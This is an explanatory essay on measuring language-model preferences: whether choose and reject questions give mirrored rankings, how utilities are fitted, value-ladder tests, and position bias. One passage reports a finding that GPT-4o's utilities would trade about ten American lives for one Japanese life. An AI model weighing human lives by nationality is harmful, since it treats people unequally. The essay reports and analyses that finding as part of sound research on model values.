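# Do "More" and "Less" Questions Reveal the Same Preferences in Language Models?

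## Asking which option is preferred and which is not

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and then writes replies to users. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers who want to know what a model values often describe two outcomes and ask it to pick one. They repeat this for many pairs and use the picks to rank all the outcomes. This method assumes that it makes no difference whether the question asks for the better outcome or the worse one.

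In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare very different outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." Suppose a researcher shows a model these two outcomes and asks, "Which do you prefer more?" Then, in a fresh conversation, the researcher shows it the same outcomes in the same order and asks, "Which do you prefer less?" With only two options, ranking one higher means ranking the other lower, so a model that picks the fall in poverty for "more" should pick the kayak for "less". The "less" question therefore seems redundant.

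("Prefer" here describes a pattern in a model's answers. It leaves open whether the model feels or wants anything.)

### The terms

A forced-choice question shows two options and requires the respondent to name one. Mazeika and colleagues asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B". *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a version of a moral-dilemma test in which the model can also answer "Equal" or "Depends", and the ranking uses only the decisive answers. This difference matters for the mirror argument because a model that is allowed to answer "Equal" can do so for both questions without contradicting itself. Under forced choice, a model with no preference must still pick an option each time, so a single pair of mismatched answers may reflect only that lack of preference.

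A question in the choose frame asks which of two options is better, preferred more, or to be awarded something. A question in the reject frame asks which of the same two is worse, preferred less, or to be turned down.

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from best to worst. The preferences must cover every pair of outcomes, with ties allowed, and they must be transitive, so someone who prefers a kayak to a horse and a horse to a parrot must also prefer the kayak to the parrot. One can then give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that better outcomes have larger numbers. If only the order matters, the scale is arbitrary, and 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 20, 300. Researchers who fit utilities to a model's choices also want the gap between two utilities to predict how often the model chooses one outcome over the other.

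In these terms, the choose frame is a request for the outcome with the larger utility and the reject frame is a request for the one with the smaller, so the same utilities should determine both answers. This is a special case of procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same ordering. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2012), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, list it among the assumptions of rational choice models. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, points out that without it nobody can represent a person's preferences as the maximization of utility, and asks in what sense the preferences exist if different procedures give different orderings.

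Models do not always give the same reply twice, because the software usually samples from several possible replies, so researchers ask each question repeatedly and record shares. The mirror expectation then means that, for a given pair, the share of answers choosing an option and the share rejecting it should add up to 1. This is called complementarity. Here are three made-up results for the poverty outcome, with each question asked 100 times.

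| "Prefer more": times the model names poverty | "Prefer less": times the model names poverty | Sum of shares | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1.00 | Complementarity holds |
| 80 | 35 | 1.15 | Strength change |
| 80 | 60 | 1.40 | Order reversal |

With 35 rejections, the fall in poverty still beats the kayak in both frames. It is chosen 80 times in one frame and is not rejected 65 times in the other, so only the strength of the preference changes. With 60 rejections, it is the majority answer to both questions, and rankings built from the two frames would conflict on this pair. The kayak's shares then sum to 0.60, as far below 1 as the other outcome's sum of 1.40 is above it.

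A real ordering has to satisfy complementarity, give or take sampling noise, but many other response patterns do too, so a sum of 1 is weaker evidence of an ordering than it looks. A model that picks at random will name the poverty outcome about 50 times in each frame, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A model that always answers "A" will get the same result if the researcher shows the pair equally often in both orders.

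### Reversing the question, redescribing the outcomes, changing the act

Psychology and AI research both use several ways of asking a question "the other way round", and results from one method may not hold for another.

Reversing a question changes the direction of the comparison, such as from "more" to "less" or "better" to "worse", but leaves the options the same. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) distinguishes this from paraphrasing in factual comparisons. Asking "Which city is larger?" in three different ways only paraphrases the question, while asking "Which city is smaller?" reverses it. A model with perfect knowledge of the world would order the cities the same way under all of these wordings, but a model could be consistent across paraphrases and still contradict itself when the question is reversed.

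Researchers often check preferences by rewording the question without changing its direction. For example, one of the rewordings that Mazeika and colleagues give is "Which of these choices would you select?", which still asks the model to choose an option. They found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly moved under such changes, which suggests that the utilities don't depend much on phrasing, but doesn't show whether they would hold if the question asked which option is not preferred.

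Rewording a question without reversing its direction can also change a model's answers, at least for trivial preferences. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had a language model expand "Which of these two names do you prefer?" into 50 near-equivalent questions. They then asked each tested model to compare 200 pairs each of baby names, invented city names and plain numbers, in both orders and under every wording, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per kind of item. All 21 tendencies they charted, such as favouring larger numbers, varied across the wordings by more than chance would produce. The reason is clear in one case, where a model asked which of two names it "would put first" overwhelmingly gave the one that comes first in the alphabet. Blumer and colleagues found no obvious reason for the effects of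 other wordings.

This sets a baseline for any test of reversal. If a model's choices change when "prefer" becomes "select", we should expect some inconsistency between its "more" and "less" answers too. The interesting quantity is how much inconsistency the reversal adds beyond what rewording alone causes.

Finding a true reversal also takes some care. When two people are compared and there are no ties, "more confident" and "less confident" are exact complements, but "more confident" and "more insecure" are not, though they sound like opposites. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, recall a 1999 experiment in which 61 percent of American respondents judged Ronald Reagan more confident than John Major and 71 percent judged Reagan more insecure, a total of 132 percent. The proposed explanation is that respondents knew more about Reagan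 and so found more material to fit either adjective. Even without that explanation, the results are not contradictory, because confidence and insecurity are two properties and one man can have more of both. Verbs raise the same difficulty, since a person can neither approve of a thing nor oppose it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares two ways of flipping a moral question, swapping "approve" for "oppose" or recasting the whole sentence, and acknowledges that neither yields a perfect logical complement.

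Redescribing the outcomes changes the text of the options but not the question. In the standard example, a response program that is certain to save 200 of 600 people can also be described as one under which 400 are certain to die. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) reported in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that people's preferences shift with such descriptions.

Language models' choices can shift a great deal with wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) offered six models a safe option and a gamble in four settings (a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire). Each setting was described once by what would survive (the gain wording) and once by what would be lost (the loss wording). When the models received only the scenario, they all chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, with drops ranging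 from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under the gain wording and 38 percent of the time under the loss wording.

These large effects count against description invariance, which Slovic defines as the requirement that preferences not depend on how someone describes the options. They provide little evidence about whether "more" and "less" questions reveal the same preferences, because the model picked the option it favoured in both versions and only the text it evaluated varied. It is also arguable whether the two texts are fully equivalent, since a reader could take "200 people are saved" to leave the fate of the other 400 open. That objection doesn't apply to a more/less reversal, because both questions describe the outcomes in exactly the same words.

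Changing the act means asking the respondent to do something different with the options. In the best-known case, from *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked some people which of two divorcing parents should get sole custody of a child and asked others which parent should be denied it. For one parent, the percentage who awarded custody and the percentage who denied it added up to 119. If exactly one parent must have custody, awarding it to one has the same result as denying it to the other, but the acts are different. Denying custody sounds like a finding of fault, and a juror might reasonably look harder for faults before doing it. A total over 100 percent could reflect an unstable ranking of the parents, or a stable view of each parent combined with different standards for awarding and denying.

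In the ethical-dilemma portion of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a language model chooses which person to sacrifice. The analysis records that person as the "winner" of the pair, so a higher score means a greater chance of being sacrificed, and a low score is read as greater protection. This natural reading assumes that the same model, if asked whom to save, would produce the same list in reverse, which the procedure does not establish.

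Of these manipulations, only reversing the question is a pure test of whether the two frames give the same ordering. Even then, "which is worse?" may suggest that both options are bad, whereas "which is better?" doesn't suggest that both are good. Asking which option is "preferred more" or "preferred less" keeps this problem small.

### What "stable values" could mean

Claims that language models have stable values run together at least three properties, and evidence for one often gets used as evidence for another.

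The least demanding kind of consistency is giving the same answer when the same question is repeated. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies film preferences, describes one way to test this. It gives a model the same pair 10 times with the randomness setting at zero and requires that, on average, at least 95 percent of the answers match the majority. It also separately compares whole film rankings from five independent runs.

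A stronger property is that the ordering stays the same however the question is asked. The film study tests part of this by comparing the rankings from "Which of these two films do you prefer?" and "like more". It also includes a wording about which film suits an audience, with the prediction that its ranking will differ because it asks about something else. This is a sensible precaution, since we should expect the same ranking only from equivalent questions. It therefore matters a lot that the "more" and "less" questions are equivalent.

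Consistent answers to each question do not show that the two questions reveal the same preference. A model could name option A all 100 times when asked which option it prefers more, and all 100 times when asked which it prefers less. If it names the same option under both questions for every pair on a list, and its answers to the "more" question never form a cycle, a researcher can fit a utility scale perfectly to the answers from either question, but the two scales will be exact opposites.

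Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, make the related criticism that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of answers. They took outcomes from the list of Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most of whatever makes the outcome attractive. A model that prefers the original to a rival should also prefer the improved version to that rival. GPT-5.4's win rate never fell from one version to the next in 58.6 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning on, and in 41.3 percent with it off. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. It also varies the outcomes but keeps the question fixed, so a model could do well on it and still give inconsistent answers when the question is reversed.

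The hardest property to satisfy is that the ordering guides behaviour, meaning that it predicts what the model does when nobody is asking for its preferences. A model can lack this property even when its stated ranking is very orderly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven models in four domains. The rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4 percent, but the paper reports a gap between them and the models' behaviour.

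Whether a model's answers agree across the two questions is only loosely related to whether its preferences guide its behaviour. A model could give perfectly mirrored answers and act on none of them. It could also have a preference ordering that guides its actions but handle the word "less" badly, for instance by answering as though the question had said "more". In that case the problem would be the reject frame, the question format that uses "less", and the model's values might be as stable as claimed.

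If researchers rank outcomes by asking a model which one in each pair it prefers more, would asking which one it prefers less produce the same ranking in reverse? If not, does the strength of the preferences change, or does their order reverse? And which claims about the model's values depend on the two sets of answers agreeing?

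## How utilities are computed from a model's choices

*Utility Engineering* is an influential attempt to put a language model's preferences on a single scale. Mazeika and colleagues posted it in February 2025 and presented a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. They tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some outcomes concern the model itself ("You receive a horse"), and others concern the world, such as a new species in the Amazon or an asteroid that devastates the Earth.

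### Collecting the choices

Each prompt begins with a statement that the two options "describe observations about the state of the world", followed by a forced-choice question about which implied state of the world the model would prefer.

Because the prompt uses the word "observations", the model compares two pieces of news, and it isn't told that picking one outcome prevents the other. Its utility for a piece of news therefore depends on what it already assumes about the world. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a model that believes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to hearing that news. They say they saw little distortion from this in practice, but it makes utilities from different models hard to compare exactly.

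They ask about each pair 20 times, 10 times in each order, at the usual sampling temperature of 1, and pool the answers. A model that always replies "A" therefore picks each outcome 10 times out of 20, which they interpret as indifference.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so asking about all of them would be expensive. The researchers use 8,965 pairs, about 7 percent of the total, which still means roughly 180,000 answers per model. They choose the pairs in rounds:

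1. They start with a random set in which each outcome appears in two pairs, and fit a first set of utilities to the answers.
2. They look for untested pairs whose fitted utilities are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far.
3. They ask the model about up to 500 of these pairs, refit the utilities to all the answers, and repeat.

This focuses the questions on pairs whose answers are hardest to predict. Asking about a pair with an obvious answer, such as ten dollars versus an asteroid impact, adds little information. To check the finished scale, however, the researchers use random pairs that were not used to fit it.

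### From shares to numbers

In a random utility model, each outcome has a fixed value plus random noise, and the higher total wins the comparison. Mazeika and colleagues use a version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the noise follows a bell curve. Every outcome gets a mean μ, which is its utility, and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much its total varies from one question to the next. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the noise in one outcome is independent of the noise in the other. The difference between the two totals then also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², and the chance that x wins is

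P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z.

Suppose the fall in global poverty has μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.6, and the kayak has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.8. The means differ by 0.8, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1, so the chance that the model picks the fall in poverty is Φ(0.8), or about 79 percent. We would expect it to do so about 16 times in 20. Fitting estimates μ and σ from the observed choices. A program starts with provisional values for all 1,000 numbers (a μ and a σ for each outcome), compares the predicted shares with the observed ones, and adjusts the numbers until the two match as closely as possible.

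The means alone determine which outcome is predicted to be chosen more often. If the kayak's σ rose from 0.8 to 2, the predicted rate of choosing the fall in poverty would drop from 79 to 65 percent, which is still more than half. So no set of σs can produce a cycle, in which a model mostly picks x over y, y over z and z over x. If a model's true choice rates form a cycle, the Thurstonian model can't describe them fully.

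The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and every σ. The relative sizes of the gaps between means carry information that a ranking lacks, and it comes from the model's inconsistency. If a model always gave the same answer to each pair, we could infer the order of the outcomes but very little about the distances between them.

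The Bradley–Terry model is a common alternative that gives each outcome only one number, u:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ux − uy))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in utility between two outcomes determines the odds that one is chosen over the other. If x beats y by 4 to 1 and y beats z by 4 to 1, then x should beat z by 16 to 1, or 94 percent of the time. A Thurstonian model with equal σs predicts 95 percent, and 20 answers per pair are too few to distinguish 94 from 95. The models measure utility in different units, and the 79 percent preference for the fall in poverty corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

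Bradley–Terry treats every outcome as equally noisy, so it can't represent a language model that is unusually erratic about one particular outcome. The Thurstonian model can, because it has a separate noise level for each outcome, but this doubles the number of values to estimate.

### The case for values

Mazeika and colleagues compare each model with a baseline that answers "A" or "B" at random. These are the figures for GPT-4o:

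| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (share of answers going to the more popular outcome) | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

(Random answers score above 50 percent on confidence because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly 10 to 10.)

The cycle percentages in the table are converted from the logarithms that Mazeika and colleagues report, −1.61 and −0.484. The conversion assumes base 10, as in their plot of cycles across models. They also write that cycles fall below 1 percent in the largest models. By this conversion, GPT-4o is at 2.5 percent, which is above that level but still far below the random baseline.

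All three measures improve with capability, which the researchers assess using scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across models, the correlation with MMLU scores is 0.76 for held-out accuracy, 0.87 for confidence and −0.79 for the logarithm of the cycle rate.

These numbers support the claim that models have values more strongly than critics sometimes allow. The researchers sample each answer independently, so the model can't see its earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them. The outcomes also have little in common. If the answers came from unrelated quirks, one about money and another about animals, then knowing how a model compares a kayak with a horse and a horse with a carbon tax wouldn't help us predict how it compares the kayak with the carbon tax. But a scale built from 7 percent of the pairs predicts most of GPT-4o's answers to other pairs.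 Something in the model must stay the same across separate conversations and place very different outcomes on a common scale, which is most of what having a utility function means in decision theory.

This also partly answers the complaint that utility functions are easy to fit. The random baseline has the same 1,000 adjustable numbers but predicts held-out pairs no better than chance. A good fit on held-out pairs is therefore a real finding, whatever one concludes about values.

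Several further results point the same way:

- **Gambles.** The researchers asked models to compare gambles, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing, and fitted a utility to each gamble. In more capable models this utility comes closer to the average of the utilities of the possible results. This is an independent check on the spacing of the scale, because a scale with the right order and the wrong distances would generally fail it.
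- **Means to an end.** In 20 small scenarios, such as one in which hard work makes a promotion more likely, larger models tended to value the first step in line with where it led. When the researchers swapped in unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the fit was much worse.
- **Internal activity.** A linear probe is a simple formula that reads a quantity off a model's internal activity. The researchers ran single outcomes through several models and trained probes to predict each outcome's utility. In small models the probes did little better than chance, and in larger ones they came close to the accuracy of the directly fitted scale.
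- **Open questions.** When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

Different models' utilities also become more alike as the models become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause, which could mean that the scale reflects what people generally write about good and bad outcomes. They accept that this is a kind of training-data bias, but argue that it matters more than an ordinary bias because a utility scale has enough structure to guide decisions.

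The 92 percent accuracy is much better evidence that GPT-4o separates disasters from windfalls than that it has a stable preference between two similar outcomes, because random pairs include many easy ones. Suppose GPT-4o's answers followed a perfect ranking of the 500 outcomes. A scale that only sorted them into six equal groups, with random guesses for pairs within a group, would already predict about 92 percent of random pairs correctly. The real scale may well be finer than that, since some of the errors must come from noise in GPT-4o's own answers.

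### Value ladders

Ajayi and colleagues set out to test the finer structure in work from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab. They use the term "value ladder" for a series of seven versions of an outcome, with the original in the middle. Their example starts at the bottom with a person who feels "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes. In the middle, the person is simply happy for ten minutes, and at the top, the happiness is more intense than anything the person has felt before.

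Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people revised some of them. GPT-5.5 then audited the ladders. A ladder passed only if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher version in at least 95 percent of direct comparisons, put all seven shuffled versions in the intended order, and did not find strong evidence that most of the steps changed something besides the intended property. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed.

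The researchers then compared every version with the same 30 outside outcomes, 20 times each, using the question from *Utility Engineering*. Plotting how often the model chose each version over one outside outcome gives a curve with seven points, which should never fall as the versions improve. If it does, the model's preferences may form a cycle. For example, a model might prefer mild happiness to saving an alligator, saving the alligator to ordinary happiness, and ordinary happiness to mild happiness.

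When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. But across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of the curves never fell. In the alligator comparison, for example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve fell twice. The model became less likely to choose the human's happiness over the alligator's life when the happiness increased from mild to ordinary, and again at the last step, when it increased from a person's happiest-ever moments to something better still.

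| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

(Reasoning here means that the model works through the question in writing before it answers.)

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model beats the largest one in both columns, which is some evidence against the claim that coherence rises with scale. It doesn't refute the claim, because three sizes from one family are a small sample, and developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse.

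I would be wary of reading the 59.5 percent as a rate of cycles, and the Thurstonian formula shows why.

Suppose an ordinary version of an outcome has a utility 1.0 higher than the alligator's, with a combined noise of 1, so it wins 84 percent of the time. An improved version has a utility 1.2 higher than the alligator's, but the model's choices about it are more erratic, so the combined noise is 2 and it wins only 73 percent of the time. The curve falls even though the improved version has the higher utility, both versions beat the alligator, and there is no cycle. A real fall of this kind could not happen under Bradley–Terry, which gives every outcome the same noise. The ladders are therefore stronger evidence against a Bradley–Terry scale than against the one that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

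The test can also be too lenient. A flat curve never falls, so a model that always chose the alligator would get a perfect score. This may inflate the score of Claude Opus 4.6, whose curves Ajayi and colleagues describe as notably flat.

They argue that the failures are more than noise because the models' win rates are usually near 0 or 1. This gives their argument some support, since a drop from near 1 to near 0 reverses a majority. However, they set the randomness to zero, which makes a model repeat its answer whether or not it has a strong preference.

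The broad trend is much more consistent than the individual steps. To measure it, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model whose utilities rise linearly along the ladder, so each step up adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of winning, with a separate adjustment for each outside outcome. They scored its predictions for held-out comparisons by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen win gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen loss. The average AUC was 91.8 percent, compared with 66.4 percent after they shuffled the step labels. Language models clearly respond to how good an outcome is, but they often don't keep similar outcomes in a consistent order when comparing each with a third one.

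### Rewording the question

If the utilities came from the prompt and not from the model, changing the prompt should change them. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with five kinds of change:

- **Language:** English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- **Syntax:** different capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- **Wording:** different phrasings of the question.
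- **Labels:** pairs such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y in place of A and B.
- **Context:** long software-engineering logs placed before the question.

For each change, they refitted the utilities and correlated them with those from the other versions. They report high correlations throughout, well above those for randomly generated utilities. In the software test, they also tracked seven outcomes through ten stages of a growing log and found almost no drift.

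The measure can detect a change in preferences. When the researchers told a model to answer as various politicians, its utilities when answering as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. So the high correlations after rewording are evidence that the model's preferences stayed similar.

Correlations between two sets of utilities are less informative about close pairs. If the two sets follow a joint normal distribution and correlate at 0.95, they still put about 10 percent of all pairs in opposite orders. At 0.99, the figure is between 4 and 5 percent. Most of those pairs will have utilities that are close together, and these are also the pairs where changing the question is most likely to change the answer.

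Individual answers can be unstable even when a scale fitted to thousands of them, averaged over both orders, changes little. This may help explain why other researchers have reached a more pessimistic conclusion. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) reports strong position bias and volatile answers when prompts about models' values are styled differently, whichever scoring method is used.

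Mazeika and colleagues don't describe any of the five changes as reversing the question. Both wordings they quote are choose frames, and so are the value-ladder prompts. The text of the NeurIPS version doesn't describe any question about which outcome the model prefers less.

### Why one frame is not enough

Both formulas predict the answers to a reject question, assuming the model names the outcome with the lower total. In the earlier example, the model chooses the fall in poverty 79 percent of the time, so it should name it as the less preferred outcome 21 percent of the time. The fit does not test this assumption because it uses only answers to the choose question. Its accuracy would be 92 percent however the model answered the reject question.

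The proviso could fail without any sign of trouble in the choose frame. Suppose a model's answers depend on how good an outcome is and on how prominent it is, meaning how readily the model names it whatever the question. Both goodness and prominence make the model more likely to name an outcome when the question asks which one it prefers. When the question asks which one it prefers less, goodness makes the model less likely to name the outcome, but prominence still makes it more likely.

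Suppose the fall in poverty scores 0.2 higher than the kayak on goodness and 0.5 higher on prominence, with a combined noise of 1. In the choose frame it leads by 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the model names it 76 percent of the time. In the reject frame it leads by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the model names it 62 percent of the time. The two shares add up to 1.38, and the reject frame ranks the two options in the opposite order from the choose frame.

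If every outcome has a fixed amount of goodness and a fixed amount of prominence, a Thurstonian scale describes the choose answers perfectly. Cycles appear only by chance, and the scale predicts new pairs as well as the noise allows. The reject answers fit their own scale equally well. A researcher with only the choose answers would measure the sum of goodness and prominence and call it utility. With both sets of answers, the researcher can separate the two. If the choose value is 0.7 and the reject value is 0.3, half their difference gives 0.2 for goodness and half their sum gives 0.5 for prominence.

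The evidence from internal activity doesn't settle whether the utilities reflect goodness alone or goodness plus prominence. The probes read the model's response to a single outcome, before any question about "more" or "less" could affect it. But the researchers trained the probes to predict utilities from the choose frame, and a probe can pick up a sum of goodness and prominence as easily as goodness alone.

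Some of the study's most striking results could change even if the two frames agreed on every ranking. To compare how a model values lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. They used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, that ratio corresponds to a utility gap of a × ln(10). If the reject frame halved this gap and left a unchanged, Japan would still rank above the United States, but the ratio would drop from ten to about three.

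## How to test whether both questions give the same ordering

Mazeika and colleagues asked models only which outcome they would prefer, so checking their scale against the reject frame requires a second set of answers. The researcher asks the model about each pair four times, each time in a new conversation. Both the choose frame and the reject frame are used once with x listed first and once with y listed first.

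### The mismatch on a single pair

For two outcomes x and y, let P_choose(x) be the share of choose-frame answers that name x, and P_reject(x) the share of reject-frame answers that name x, each averaged over the two orders. Complementarity requires these to add up to 1, so the mismatch is

E(x) = P_choose(x) + P_reject(x) − 1

Under forced choice, every answer that doesn't name x names y. So P_choose(y) = 1 − P_choose(x) and P_reject(y) = 1 − P_reject(x), which gives

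E(y) = (1 − P_choose(x)) + (1 − P_reject(x)) − 1 = −E(x)

An excess for x is therefore an equal deficit for y. It would be a mistake to read a positive E as a sign that the model has mixed feelings about x in particular, because a negative E for y describes exactly the same answers. (If the model sometimes refuses to answer, the two mismatches no longer cancel, so a researcher should report refusals separately for each frame.)

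E is also the difference between x's win rates in the two frames. In the reject frame, x wins when the model names y, so its win rate is 1 − P_reject(x). Subtracting that from P_choose(x) gives E.

Suppose x's Bradley–Terry score is 1.0 higher than y's when the model chooses but only 0.5 higher when it rejects. The model then chooses x with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.0) = 0.731 and rejects it with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 0.378, so E is 0.731 + 0.378 − 1, or about 0.11. The strength of the preference has changed but the ordering hasn't, since the model favors x 73 percent of the time when choosing and 62 percent of the time when rejecting.

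If the reject frame halves every gap on the list, E is positive for the better outcome in every pair and never exceeds about 0.15. We would see this pattern if the model had the same values in both frames but answered the reject question more erratically.

The order reverses only if something else changes. Let x be an enriched option with 3 units of good features and 3 units of bad ones, and let y have none of either. Suppose good features get a weight of 0.6 and bad ones 0.4 when the model chooses, and the weights swap when it rejects, a pattern psychologists call compatibility. When the model chooses, x is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 and y is worth 0, so the model chooses x with probability 0.646. When it rejects, x is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.6 and y is still worth 0, so the model rejects x with probability 0.646. E is about 0.29, and x is the majority answer to both questions.

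The goodness and prominence account also fits these numbers. With these weights, an option with g units of good features and b units of bad ones, compared with an empty rival, has a goodness of 0.5(g − b) and a prominence of 0.1(g + b). Option x therefore has a goodness of 0 and a prominence of 0.6. A model that shifts its weights and a model that tends to name whichever option has more features, good or bad, would give identical answers here, so we can't use E to distinguish them.

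E alone doesn't show whether the order has reversed, either. An E of 0.20 can come from shares of 0.95 and 0.25, where the order stays the same, or from shares of 0.55 and 0.65, where it reverses. Only a mismatch larger than 0.5 in either direction guarantees a reversal, because when the order stays the same, both win rates are on the same side of one half, so they can't differ by more than 0.5. It is best to publish both shares along with E.

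### Position bias

Suppose a model always answers "A". If x is always option A, the model both chooses and rejects x every time, so E is 1, the largest possible contradiction. If x is always option B, E is −1. Averaging over both orders brings E to zero, so the contradiction came entirely from the order of the options.

The researcher has to balance the order of the options separately for the "more" and "less" questions, because a model's position bias can depend on the wording. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two conflicting passages, each recommending one word of a pair such as Agile and Waterfall, and asked which to use. The model favoured the first passage in all ten versions of the prompt, but the size of the effect varied about fivefold, from 0.17 to 0.88 in log-odds. The direction of the bias can also change. Brocai and Becker (2026), in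 *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had models compare texts in both orders. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, it had favoured the text shown first 97 percent of the time when judging which school text was easier to read, but only 3 percent of the time when comparing student essays.

Balancing the order of the options only partly removes the effect of position bias, because the bias still pulls the averaged shares toward one half. Suppose x is worth 1.0 more than y in both frames, with no position bias in the choose frame and a pull of 2.0 toward the first option in the reject frame. The model chooses x with probability 0.731. It rejects x with probability 0.731 when x comes first and 0.047 when x comes second, which averages to 0.389. E is 0.12, slightly more than in the example of a strength change, although the values are the same in both frames. This kind of bias can't produce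 an order reversal, because the averaged share always stays on the correct side of one half.

Averaging log-odds instead of shares solves this problem. In this example, the log-odds of rejecting x are +1 and −3 in the two orders, so they average −1, the correct gap with its sign flipped.

Fitch's design crosses two factors so that simple sums isolate each influence, and the same approach works here. Let C₁ and C₂ be the log-odds that the model names x in the choose frame when x is listed first and second, and let R₁ and R₂ be the same for the reject frame. Then:

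- **Goodness** is (C₁ + C₂ − R₁ − R₂) / 4.
- **Prominence** is (C₁ + C₂ + R₁ + R₂) / 4.
- **Position bias**, averaged over the frames, is (C₁ − C₂ + R₁ − R₂) / 4.
- **Change in position bias** between the frames is (C₁ − C₂ − R₁ + R₂) / 4.

Goodness and prominence here are differences between x and y. A model that always answers "A" scores zero on everything except position bias. A model that answers "less" questions as if they were "more" questions has a goodness of zero, and its whole preference appears as prominence.

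Log-odds calculated from answer counts are infinite when a model gives the same answer every time. Fitch avoided this by reading the probabilities of the two answer words from the model. If a developer doesn't provide those probabilities, adding 0.5 to each answer's count is a rough substitute.

### Do order effects mean indifference?

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks the same letter even when the options are swapped is expressing indifference, because a forced choice gives it no other way to do so. In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It picked the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000, the money in both orders when it was $10,000, and "A" in both orders when it was $3,000. On a sample of pairs where the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B".

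They also fitted utilities with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging predicted held-out choices markedly better across a wide range of models. They regard this as strong evidence that order effects represent indifference.

In the car example, GPT-4o's answers changed sensibly with the amount, which is good evidence that it read the question but weaker evidence that it was indifferent at $3,000. Suppose GPT-4o has a constant bias of 4.0 toward "A" and values the car 0.5 more than the money. It will answer "A" 98.9 percent of the time when the car is listed first and 97.1 percent of the time when the money is. In 20 answers, a researcher would see almost nothing but "A", and the car's balanced share would be 51 percent, so the model would look indifferent even though it prefers the car. A run of "A"s shows only that the gap between the outcomes is smaller than the bias toward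 the letter. The improved predictions don't establish indifference either, since averaging would help with any bias toward a letter, whatever its cause.

Brocai and Becker's results support a moderate version of the indifference reading. They sorted pairs of texts by how far apart human raters had placed them. On the readability task, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66 percent of the closest quarter of pairs and 96 percent of the farthest quarter, so its order effects occurred mostly in pairs that were hard to separate. But Gemma-3-4B, a small model, was consistent on only 46 percent of the farthest quarter, and whenever its verdict changed with the order, it had picked the text shown first both times. Indifference is a poor explanation for this, because people saw a large difference between those texts. Gemma-3-4B's answers were still quite informative, since the ranking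 built from them correlated at 0.68 with the human ranking, about as well as GPT-5.4-nano's.

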